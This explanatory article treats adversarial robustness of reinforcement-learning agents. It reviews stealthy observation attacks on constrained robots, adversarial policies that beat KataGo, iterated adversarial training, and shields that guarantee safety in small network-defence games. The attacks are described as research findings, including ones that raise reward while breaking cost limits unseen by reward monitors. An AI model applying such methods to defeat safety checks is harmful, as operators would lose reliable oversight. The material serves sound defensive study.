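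Calculating an exact best response covers every attacker without trying each one. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game and finds the attacker's best result from each state. If the best attacker has no chance of reaching an unsafe state, the policy is safe against every attacker in that model. For a policy in Leduc poker, the exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second, while the learned approximation used by Timbers and colleagues takes 150 seconds. The exact calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

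Smoothness assumptions can also extend test results to untested cases. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle, and its clearance changes by at most twice the distance the obstacle is moved. If tests with the obstacle at every whole centimetre all show a clearance of more than one centimetre, the robot never touches it at any position in between. Each of those positions is within half a centimetre of a tested one, so the clearance differs by at most one centimetre. The twenty-choice attack isn't smooth in this way, since changing one choice can turn a harmless sequence into the winning one.

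Another type of smoothness limits the attacker. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) considers adversaries who adapt to what they see but can't concentrate on a single worst input. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same condition, which is a bound on the earlier ratio w with a uniform distribution in place of P.

To see how much imprecision this takes, suppose the attacker knows the winning sequence but slips on each choice with some probability. With a slip rate of 10%, the attacker still wins 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. The ratio w falls to about 127,000, but the bound from 10,000 clean trials is still 38, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The slip rate would have to exceed 35% before the bound dropped below 5%. Some attackers may slip that often, but a program that sends exact commands to a computer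 does not.

### All engineering relies on tests

People may object that this standard is too strict, because nobody can prove that a bridge will never fall. Engineers test materials and models and extrapolate from the results, and most bridges stay up.

Wind doesn't depend on where a structure is weak, and future weather resembles past weather closely enough for w to be small, so test results carry over. An intruder who studies the defender can put all their effort into one rare weakness, which makes w enormous. In any case, engineers of dangerous systems don't rely on tests alone. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method achieves this for conventional safety-critical systems by testing their outward behavior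 alone. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 5,700 years at a minute per trial.

A failed search for an attack is evidence of safety, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an attack if one existed. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a system fail) that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 9, and a second independent failure brings the total reduction to a factor of 81. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable systems rather than 10%, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

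To learn the 90% figure, testers have to run the campaign on systems with a known weakness. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the success rate. In network defence, a tester could plant a weakness and see whether the red team finds it. If it does, a clean result would be much more convincing, although the team might still miss a weakness that nobody thought of. Ten thousand random trials would find the twenty-choice attack only 0.95% of the time, so finding nothing should lower the odds that such an attack exists by about 1%.

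### Real attackers have limits

It also seems unfair to assume an attacker who knows the one winning sequence. Real intruders have limited time, money and information, and they may get caught. If an intruder has no information and gets only one attempt, the twenty-choice defender has a 99.9999% chance of stopping it. That is good protection, and a designer may reasonably decide it's enough.

Realistic limits on the attacker are best written into the threat model. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never removes a position from which the defender can guarantee safety, so a realistic limit can make the policy claim easier to satisfy. But the claim still has to hold for every attacker within the limit. An attacker with only two destructive actions may use them at the worst possible moment, and testing against some such attackers doesn't cover the others.

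A limit on what an attacker can do is also more dependable than a limit on what it knows. Someone may leak the defender's weights, or an attacker may build a copy of the system and search it for weaknesses without risk of being caught. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the effort needed to find an exploit as a measure of strength. In Go, the attacker took longer to succeed when the program searched more moves ahead, but the attack worked at every setting they tried. Many attackers can also share the work. If a thousand of them each make 10,000 random attempts at the twenty-choice attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.99%, and that attacker can tell the others how.

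## What happens when the attacker is chosen after the agent has been trained?

A tester can freeze a trained policy and then search for the attacker that does it the most harm. Researchers have done this to simulated robots trained with a Lagrange multiplier and to a Go program that plays better than any human. In both cases, an agent with an excellent record did very badly against the new attacker. They then retrained such agents against the attacks, sometimes for several rounds, with mixed results.

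### Slightly false readings

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on constrained agents in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*. Their attacker can only change the policy's observations, each number by at most ε, and can't push the robot or move its surroundings. If the true state is s, the policy receives a false reading ν(s) and acts on it, while the robot continues from s. An attacker strategy is a rule ν, and the threat model contains every rule that stays within ε.

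The analysis starts from "tempting" policies, which earn more reward than the best policy within the cost budget. Every tempting policy must exceed the budget, because no policy within it can earn more than the best one. For the delivery robot with its 2% crash limit, every policy that takes the shortcut on more than 40% of trips is tempting.

An attacker can therefore cause harm by increasing the robot's reward. If it falsifies the readings so that the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, the reward rises to 10 and the crash rate to 5%. An operator who monitors only the reward sees an improvement. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it doesn't reduce the reward.

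The best policy also uses its whole cost budget, as complementary slackness implies. If any budget were left, the agent could earn more reward by following a tempting policy in some episodes until the average cost reached the budget. Any attack that raises the best policy's expected cost therefore exceeds the budget.

This suggests two attackers. The maximum-cost attacker uses the rule ν that gives the highest expected cost, and the maximum-reward attacker uses the one that gives the highest expected return. If the second attacker raises the best policy's return even slightly, the robot is following a tempting policy and must be over budget. Neither attacker needs to randomise, because the robot's policy is fixed and the attacker therefore faces an ordinary decision problem, with false readings as its actions.

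### Safe without an attack, unsafe with one

The researchers trained a car, a drone and a walking robot called Ant using PPO and the PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, with a cost limit of 5 per episode. Each robot had a Run task and a Circle task. In Run, it earns reward for moving fast along a corridor and incurs cost for speeding or leaving the corridor. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. The attacker could change each reading by 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The results are averages over 5 seeds and 50 episodes.

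| Task | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 184 | 184 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 79 | 79 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 66 | 121 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 39 | 89 | 447 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 24 | 20 | 707 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 67 | 81 | 187 | 232 |

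All six policies stay within the limit without an attack and far exceed it under both attacks. A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 is nearly one unit per step. The car also earns 11% more reward.

Four of the six policies had average costs well below 5 before the attack, but this unused budget didn't protect them. On Drone-Run, the cost rose from 0 to 79. The boundary argument explains why optimisation tends to leave no margin, but a margin of a few units would have been much too small to absorb the damage here.

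Training with random noise in the readings didn't help on Car-Run either. The resulting policy had a cost of 0 without an attack and 1 under random noise, but about 184 under each of the two new attacks. It had learned to cope with typical errors, but not with an attacker who looks for the worst error within the same range.

The result also depends heavily on which attack the tester tries. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning were mostly designed to reduce reward. On Car-Run, an attack that minimises reward left the standard policy with a cost of 0, because a robot that earns less reward often stays away from danger. Random noise produced a cost of 17. A tester who used only the reward-minimising attack would have concluded that the policy was safe.

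Other constrained algorithms had the same weakness. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost of FOCOPS from 0 to 27 and the cost of CVPO from 0.02 to 23. With a third algorithm, which rewards randomness, the cost under attack was 168 at the highest temperature and 42 at the lowest. Massiani and colleagues had found that higher temperatures made agents more robust to random disturbances, but that benefit doesn't seem to extend to disturbances chosen by an attacker.

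### Retraining against the attack

The usual response is adversarial training, in which the attacker is active while the agent learns. Liu and colleagues let the attacker falsify the readings in every training episode and updated it as the policy changed. They increased ε gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the agent from exploring. The next table shows the policies they trained against the maximum-cost attacker.

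| Task | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack | Reward lost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 | 35% |

This is a big improvement, although it greatly reduces reward on most tasks. All six policies meet the limit of 5 against the attacker from their own training, but five of them exceed it against the maximum-reward attacker.

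That second result is surprising because the paper includes a guarantee that seems to rule it out. If a policy's expected cost is within the budget under the maximum-cost attacker, it is within the budget under every attacker in the threat model, since by definition no other attacker causes a higher expected cost. A single test against the maximum-cost attacker would therefore cover all of them, but it would show only that the average cost is within the budget, not that the policy avoids every unsafe step.

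The guarantee holds only if the attacker reaches the exact maximum, and the attacker in the experiments evidently didn't. A true maximum-cost attacker can't cause less cost than a maximum-reward attacker. A true maximum-reward attacker can't lower the reward, because it could always leave the readings unchanged, but the reward on Car-Circle fell from 447 to 296. The theorem discounts later costs and rewards, unlike the tables, but this difference probably can't explain such large gaps.

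The program used in place of the exact attacker only approximates it. It finds each false reading by following the gradient of a neural network's cost estimate for up to 200 small steps, so it may stop at a local maximum. The network learns from samples to estimate the policy's long-run cost without further attacks, so the program chooses each false reading as if it were the last.

Training against the maximum-reward attacker gives a weaker guarantee, even if the maximum is found exactly. It ensures only that no attacker in the threat model can turn the policy into a tempting one, and a policy that earns little reward can still cause harm. Policies trained this way did fairly well, with costs between 0.02 and 6.8 under the two new attacks. But on Drone-Circle, an older attack that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible raised the cost to 12.3.

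A second theorem needs no attacker. Suppose the policy is smooth, meaning that changing the reading by some distance shifts at most L times that distance of the probability between actions. Let κ be the budget, C the highest cost of a single step, and p the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step. For a policy that meets the budget without an attack, the expected cost under any attack is at most

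κ + 2LεC · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

This bound covers the whole threat model, but it is very loose. The experiments used γ = 0.995. With C = 1 and p = 1, the bound limits the cost added by the attack to 5 only if Lε is about 0.00006 or less, which means that no false reading shifts more than 0.006% of the probability between actions. If Lε is above about 0.0012, the bound exceeds 200, the highest discounted cost any policy can have. Reducing p hardly helps, because γ/(1 − γ) is already 199.

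### Newer attacks on the same defences

Later researchers have tested these retrained policies with attacks that didn't exist when the training method was designed. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one that links the false readings over time, so the changes can grow from step to step. On a task called Ball-Run, a policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker had a cost of 4.6 under that attacker and 29.3 under the new one. On Ball-Circle, its cost rose from 8.6 to 25.3. On two car tasks, the new attack was about as harmful as the old one.

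Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that accounts for attacks at every step, not just the next. For each state, it works out which actions a false reading could induce and assumes the agent takes the worst of them. They prove that the exact version of this calculation gives the policy's true worst-case cost. In practice, a neural network learns to estimate that cost, and the agent trains to keep the estimate within the budget.

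The new policies had costs of only 0.2 to 3.8 under the new attack, but under the old maximum-cost attack they had higher average costs than the older defence on all four tasks, for example 15.6 compared with 8.6 on Ball-Circle. The spread between runs is large, so the ranking is uncertain, but each defence tends to do best against the attack it was built for. The paper also reports that its method reduces cost by up to 190 times, but this is relative to a policy trained on random noise. On the same task, the method's cost was 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the older adversarial training.

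These attackers use the policy's own weights and cost estimates, which may be more than a real attacker would know. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker without that access. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in the same kind of environment. It learns which situations the safe agent avoids, trains a substitute policy, and uses the substitute to plan its false readings. It never queries the real policy before the attack.

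With the largest changes they tried, the average cost on CarRun rose from 0.1 to 257 in episodes of up to 300 steps, and on CarCircle from 1.1 to 125. In a driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while the reward fell only from 257 to 247. In 7 of the 15 combinations of task and ε they tested, their attack caused more cost than both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward attack. An attacker with less information should never cause more cost than a true maximum-cost attacker, so this confirms that the implemented maximum-cost attack does not reach the true maximum.

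Keeping the policy secret helps little, because recordings from a different policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings from the policy under attack.

Fan and colleagues then attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, with ε at 0.10. This is two to four times the range used in training, so even an exact guarantee wouldn't have applied. On CarCircle, training against the maximum-cost attacker reduced the cost from 97 without a defence to 65, but on DroneRun it raised the cost from 66 to 108. A different defence, which penalises the policy when a false reading would change its choice of actions, reduced the cost to 0.8 on CarCircle and 0 on DroneRun. This defence makes the policy smoother, as the smoothness theorem recommends, but the reward on DroneRun fell by about half.

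The original 2022 test had ranked the two defences the other way round. On Car-Circle, under the maximum-cost attack with ε at 0.05, the smoother policies had a cost of 91 and the adversarially trained ones 1.4. The later study tested only one policy per defence and task, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who relied on only one of the studies would have chosen a different defence depending on which one it was.

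The same study includes a test with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The attacker altered the robot's processed camera images and motion readings, which requires having already broken into its perception software. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but never in 20 runs without an attack or in 5 runs with random changes of the same size.

These experiments all rely on small changes to continuous readings. Such changes are impossible when a network defender receives one alarm bit per host, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. The attacker mostly influences what the defender observes by taking actions in the network, much as an opponent in a game does by making moves.

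### An opponent that only makes legal moves

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020. Their attacker is another player in the same environment and can take only ordinary actions. The first targets were simulated robots with less than human skill, and an attacker could often win by causing small changes in their movements. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

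KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The researchers froze KataGo and trained an attacker by playing it against the program. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. After training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early.

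The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbids such passes, which hardly affected its strength, and trained a second attacker. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched KataGo at ten million visits. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

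The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs who themselves lose to KataGo. A tester who tried stronger and stronger human players would therefore never have met an opponent like this. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training left it with a serious weakness that its excellent results had not revealed.

KataGo's developer trained it to win, without a soft safety method or a cost budget, and losing a game of Go harms nobody. The win rates therefore don't predict how often a constrained robot or a network defender would fail. The method of attack still applies to these systems, because the attacker needs only a frozen policy and a way to play against it, however that policy was trained. Part of the explanation also applies, because a loss lowers KataGo's reward just as a penalty would, and training can discourage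 only the kinds of loss that occur during it.

KataGo was better prepared than most softly trained defenders in one respect, because its training opponent improved along with it. Many network defenders train against a fixed script. Masukawa and colleagues trained an attack planner against already trained CAGE 4 defenders, and their results suggest that these defenders have weaknesses similar to KataGo's. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and agents trained on simpler tasks may have fewer undetected weaknesses.

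### Several rounds of defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. The original attacker never beat the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and its win rate rose to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also found a second attacker, which instead tricks KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

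The developer also added examples of the new attacks to the training games. Another ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when the program used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested a more systematic defence with nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds nearly every time. But the ninth attacker, which trained against that final defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits.

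The successful attackers in this experiment all used some version of the ring trick, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find every version about equally easy to counter. The defender seems to have learned the particular versions it met rather than the general idea. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, didn't remove the weakness either.

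The defences made the programs harder to beat when they searched deeply. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the unprotected program at 4,096 visits. An attacker with little computing power might give up against the defended programs, but each of them still lost to an attacker that took much less computing power to train than the program did.

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the defenders they had trained to beat. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they could have reported a defender that a dedicated attacker had failed to exploit. But the ninth attacker beat those defenders too, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

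### When would the rounds end in a proof?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, also trains the two sides in turn. A simulated robot first learns to move while an attacker applies limited forces to it, and then the attacker learns while the robot's policy stays fixed.

Training the defender and attacker in turns can lead to an endless cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that trains against rock learns to play paper. The attacker then switches to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper, and so on. After every update, the defender beats the current attacker but loses to the next one.

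Population methods avoid this by keeping the old strategies. The best known is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each side keeps a list of strategies and adds a best response to the equilibrium mix of the other's list, as in the method for network security games in the previous section. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with rock, they stay identical and the process runs as follows.

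| Round | Strategies on each list | Equilibrium mix | Best response to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing does better than a draw on average |

The process stops in round 3. This proves that the defender's mix has zero exploitability, because we have checked every possible reply to it and none gains anything.

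The policy claim requires that even the best attacker has no chance of causing harm. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the attacker causes harm in 10% of episodes at equilibrium. The process stops because neither side can do better, but the defender isn't safe. If the best responses are exact, this outcome also proves that no defence in the model is safe. Every defence suffers harm at least 10% of the time against the attacker's equilibrium mix, so at least one attacker in that mix can harm it.

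If each side has finitely many strategies, exact best responses also guarantee that the process will stop, because every round before the last adds a new strategy. This may take a very long time, because even the twenty-choice attack has over a million fixed sequences, and an attacker that reacts to the defender has many more strategies.

In large problems, both RARL and PSRO rely on trained attackers, so the process can stop just because training failed to find a better attack, as seemed to happen in the weaker rounds of the Go experiment. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, but a safety proof requires an upper bound.

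An upper bound can be useful without being exact. If a calculation shows that no false reading can push a robot's expected cost above 4, the robot meets a budget of 5, even if the true worst case is 2. The smoothness theorem gives such a bound, but it is too loose to help with the robots in the experiments. The defence of Xu and colleagues also begins by bounding the actions that a false reading could induce. A neural network then estimates the long-run cost of those actions, and if its estimate is too low, the policy can exceed the budget without any warning in training.

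## How does a formal method decide whether a winning attack exists?

A formal method can start from the harm, whereas a test runs an episode forwards and checks whether harm occurs. The method takes a model of the system, marks every unsafe state, and works backwards to find all the states from which an attacker can force the system into an unsafe one. If the starting state is among these, no defence in the model is safe. Otherwise, a safe defence exists, and the same calculation produces it.

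### Working backwards

The model is a safety game with a finite number of positions, each belonging to the attacker or the defender, like the five-position game in the first section.

The attractor is the set of positions from which the attacker can force harm. To compute it, a program starts with the unsafe positions and makes repeated passes over the others, using two rules:

- An attacker position joins the attractor if at least one of its moves leads into it.
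- A defender position joins only if every one of its moves leads into it.

The rules differ because the attacker needs only one good move, while the defender loses only when it has no good move. The program stops when a pass adds no new positions. The remaining positions form the winning region, where the defender can always prevent harm. This is the viability kernel from the section on penalties, with an opponent added.

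In the five-position game, only U is unsafe. In the first pass, a2 joins the attractor because the attacker can move from there to U. Position d1 stays out because the defender can still move to a1. Position d2 stays out because its only move leads to a1, and a1 stays out because it leads only to d1 and d2. The second pass adds nothing. The attractor is therefore U and a2, and the winning region is a1, d1 and d2.

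A shield lists the moves that keep play inside the winning region. Here it permits only a1 at d1. This rule is a safe defence, which proves that one exists.

The policy claim depends on p, the probability that the trained policy moves from d1 to a2. To check a particular policy, the program adds a defender position to the attractor if the policy has any chance of moving from that position into the attractor. With p = 0, the result is the same as before. With any higher p, the program adds d1, and then a1 and d2. If p is 0.001 and the attacker moves to d1 at every opportunity, it has about a 22% chance of winning within 250 visits to d1.

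Working backwards also finds the twenty-choice attack that 10,000 random trials almost always miss. The model only needs to record how many choices the attacker has made and whether they all match the winning sequence so far, which takes 41 positions. The program starts from the position where all twenty match and steps back one choice at a time, so it has the whole sequence after twenty passes. But someone first has to write a model that includes the defender's weakness, while a tester doesn't need a model.

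### When one move is missing

Now suppose the defender can no longer move from d1 to a1. In a network, this might mean it can no longer disconnect a certain server.

| Pass | Position that joins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a2 | The attacker can move to U |
| 2 | d1 | The defender's only move leads to a2 |
| 3 | a1 | The attacker can move to d1 |
| 4 | d2 | The defender's only move leads to a1 |

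The attacker can win from every position. A position's pass number is also the number of moves the attacker needs to win from there. From a1, for example, the attacker wins in three moves, through d1 and a2 to U. Retraining can't help here, so the designer has to change the game, for instance by giving the defender its move back.

### Why a negative answer is a proof

From each position of a finite safety game, exactly one player has a winning strategy. This property is called determinacy, and it can be proved briefly from the two rules.

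Outside the attractor, the attacker has no move into it, because a position with such a move would itself be in the attractor. The defender always has at least one move that stays outside. If the defender always picks such a move, play never enters the attractor and so never reaches an unsafe position. Inside the attractor, each position has a pass number. The attacker can always move to a position with a lower number, and every defender move also leads to a lower number. If the attacker always picks such a move, the number falls with each move until play reaches an unsafe position.

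This argument holds however the players choose their moves. Randomising or remembering earlier moves does not help a defender in the attractor, because all its moves lead downwards, nor does it help an attacker facing a defender that follows the shield.

If no defence beats every attacker strategy, then each defence loses to at least one, but this could be a different strategy for each defence. Determinacy guarantees that a single attacker strategy beats every defence. Hsain and Almuhammadi write that "indefensibility is a theorem about the game, not a failure to find a strategy".

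Games with simultaneous moves can lack this property. Suppose the attacker and the defender each pick one of two servers at the same moment, and harm occurs if they pick different servers. No attack or defence is certain to work. Taking turns prevents this because each player sees the other's last move before choosing.

### A network of five hosts

Hsain and Almuhammadi applied the method to a small computer network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server, connected by six one-way links. One link comes from a forgotten VPN setting and lets an intruder go from the gateway to the workstation, bypassing the web server.

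Each host is clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. "Detected" means that the intruder holds the host and the defender knows it. The two sides take turns, and every action has only one possible outcome. The intruder can spread to a clean host along a link from one it already holds, destroy a host it holds, or do nothing. The defender can monitor a host, isolate it, restore an isolated host to clean, repair a destroyed one, or do nothing. Driving the intruder out of a host therefore takes two turns, one to isolate it and one to restore it.

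The safety rule requires that the database and the backup are never both compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time, and that at least three hosts keep running. Compromised and detected hosts count as running. The threat model allows at most two Destroy actions, including any that have no effect.

Each position has to record everything that these rules depend on:

- the condition of the five hosts (5⁵ = 3,125 combinations)
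- whose turn it is (2)
- the status of the safety rule (6)
- the number of Destroy actions so far: none, one, two or too many (4)

Multiplying these gives 150,000 positions.

The program deletes any intruder move that would exceed the Destroy limit. If it marked these moves as unsafe instead, the intruder could win by breaking its own limit, and every position where it moves would count as lost.

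| Pass | Positions added | Size of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 19,238 | 119,238 |
| 2 | 6,392 | 125,630 |
| 3 | 256 | 125,886 |
| 4 | 384 | 126,270 |

After four passes, the winning region has 23,730 positions, or about 16% of the 150,000 combinations. Many of these combinations can't occur in play, so 16% isn't the chance of a successful defence. The verdict depends only on the starting position, in which the intruder holds the gateway, the other hosts are clean and the intruder moves first. This position is in the winning region, so a safe defence exists against every intruder that stays within the limit.

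That covers an enormous number of attackers. Even without memory or randomness, an attacker strategy picks one of 15 actions at each of 75,000 positions. Before the Destroy limit rules some out, there are 15⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ such strategies, a number with about 88,000 digits. The program examines only the three million moves in the model instead of listing every strategy, and this takes a few seconds on a laptop.

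The researchers also describe a short play in which the defender nearly loses. The intruder spreads to the workstation, and the defender monitors it. The intruder then spreads to the database, the defender isolates the database, and the intruder destroys the workstation. This leaves only three hosts running, the minimum, and the intruder holds one of them, the gateway. The intruder can win on its next turn with its second Destroy action unless the defender gets a fourth host running first. Of the defender's 25 actions, only restoring the database and repairing the workstation do this under the model's rules.

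### Same verdict, different quality

Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed one thing at a time and solved the game again after each change. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other in each version, using a simple form of reinforcement learning. Both could choose only actions in the shield. For the attacker, this only enforces the Destroy limit, because no other attacker move can leave the winning region. The defender's reward rose with the share of clean hosts, and the attacker's fell by the same amount.

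| Version | Winning positions | Share of the defender's actions that the shield permits | Hosts clean in learned play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited Destroy actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must keep running | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

All five versions received a positive verdict. On average, though, only about one of the five hosts was clean in the version with 13 links, compared with about four in the version without the bypass. The winning regions of these two versions differ by only 548 positions.

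The verdict is the same for both networks because the safety rule is so weak. It allows a state in which the intruder holds every host except an isolated backup. Extra links help the intruder spread faster, leaving fewer clean hosts, but they don't limit the defender's actions. Removing the bypass left the first two passes unchanged and reduced the other two from 640 positions to 512, so the bypass only affects attacks that need at least three moves.

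Unlimited Destroy actions, by contrast, cut the permitted actions by about a third but lowered the share of clean hosts by only six points, because destroying a host never makes a clean one unclean. The version that requires only two hosts to keep running has the largest winning region because its safety rule is weaker, not because the network is better.

The shares of clean hosts are estimates, unlike the verdicts. Each share is an average over ten training runs, and both learners made 10% of their moves at random during the measurement. The learners saw the condition of the hosts but not the number of Destroy actions left. The shares also depend on how often the intruder returned, which was set to a 10% chance each time the system visited the state where every host was clean. A stronger attacker might lower the shares, but it could not break the safety rule.

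The paper is a preprint about a very small model, and it offers little evidence for negative verdicts. Besides the five versions in the table, the researchers tried 90 randomly generated networks with the original rules, and all of them were defensible. An indefensible case is easy to construct. If all five hosts had to keep running, the intruder would win on its first move by destroying the gateway. An example in which ordinary testing had left the answer in doubt would have demonstrated the method better.

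The model also lets both players see the whole position. The defender can therefore react to a compromised host before monitoring it, even though "compromised" is supposed to mean that the defender doesn't know about the compromise.

### Carrying the guarantee over to a learning agent

A positive verdict means that a safe defence exists, but a trained network may not follow it. The shield therefore restricts the network to moves that stay in the winning region. The policy claim then holds for the network and shield together, whatever the network has learned. An untrained network that picks permitted moves at random is just as safe. A planted backdoor could only make the network choose a different permitted move, provided that the shield receives the true position.

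*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. In an early version by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random.

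When a pre-shield restricts a policy that chooses randomly, the permitted actions keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield forbids the most likely one. The other two then rise to 60% and 40%. A shield can therefore make even a softmax policy exactly safe, which no finite penalty can do.

Within these limits, training can use any of the soft methods. The agent in the section on constrained optimisation learned to move from d1 to a2 because this earned it a point. With a shield, it has to move to a1 instead. It doesn't earn the point, but it stays safe against every attacker.

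A badly designed reward then affects only how well the agent performs. Hsain and Almuhammadi first rewarded their defender for each clean host and their attacker for each compromised one. Both learned to do nothing, so the researchers switched to the reward described above. The defender could not break the safety rule under either reward, so penalising it for doing so would have taught it nothing.

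Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages while a second drone may be in the way. To compute the shield, they assumed that the second drone tries to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in much less time than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many accidents. The shield probably sped up learning because avoiding the other drone was the hardest part of the task.

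Treating the environment as an opponent can also make a shield too cautious. In another example, wind may push the drone diagonally towards a building. The shield treats a rare gust as if it were certain to happen, so it rules out positions from which gusts could cause a crash within three moves. Researchers also build probabilistic shields, which allow a small risk.

When no safe action exists, a shield has nothing to permit. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements in that case, if possible. This can change the verdict from negative to positive, but the new verdict applies only to the weaker requirements.

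### Comparing three kinds of filter

A robot's state varies continuously, so a program can't list every possible state. Krasowski and colleagues instead computed a region in which the agent always has at least one action that keeps it inside, despite any disturbance within a fixed bound. An action passes the safety check if every state it could lead to lies in this region. The check never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

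They compared three ways of using such a check. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random in the main experiment. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Action masking, like a pre-shield, lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

The researchers tested the filters on balancing an upright pendulum and stabilising a small drone moving in two dimensions. They used five variants of standard learning algorithms, with ten seeds each. All the filtered agents were safe throughout training, while unfiltered agents still violated the safety limits after their performance levelled off.

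Action replacement earned the highest reward on average in the drone task and intervened much less often than projection. Projection tends to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain, so the filter soon has to intervene again. Small rounding errors can also prevent the program from finding a closest safe action. Masking is easy when the list of actions is short. For continuous actions, the researchers had to approximate the safe ones by a box centred on the full range, which excludes many safe actions, and masking gave mixed results on the drone.

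Penalizing the agent each time the filter changed its action improved the results further. With both replacement and projection, the agent earned more reward and needed fewer corrections. It even did better than the average unfiltered agent. The penalty doesn't have to make the agent safe here, so an imperfect penalty weight affects only performance.

Researchers differ on which action an agent should learn from after a shield corrects it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out, since that action earned it. In the drone experiment, this helped projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement action may be one the agent would rarely have chosen, which causes trouble for algorithms such as PPO that are designed to learn from the agent's own recent choices.

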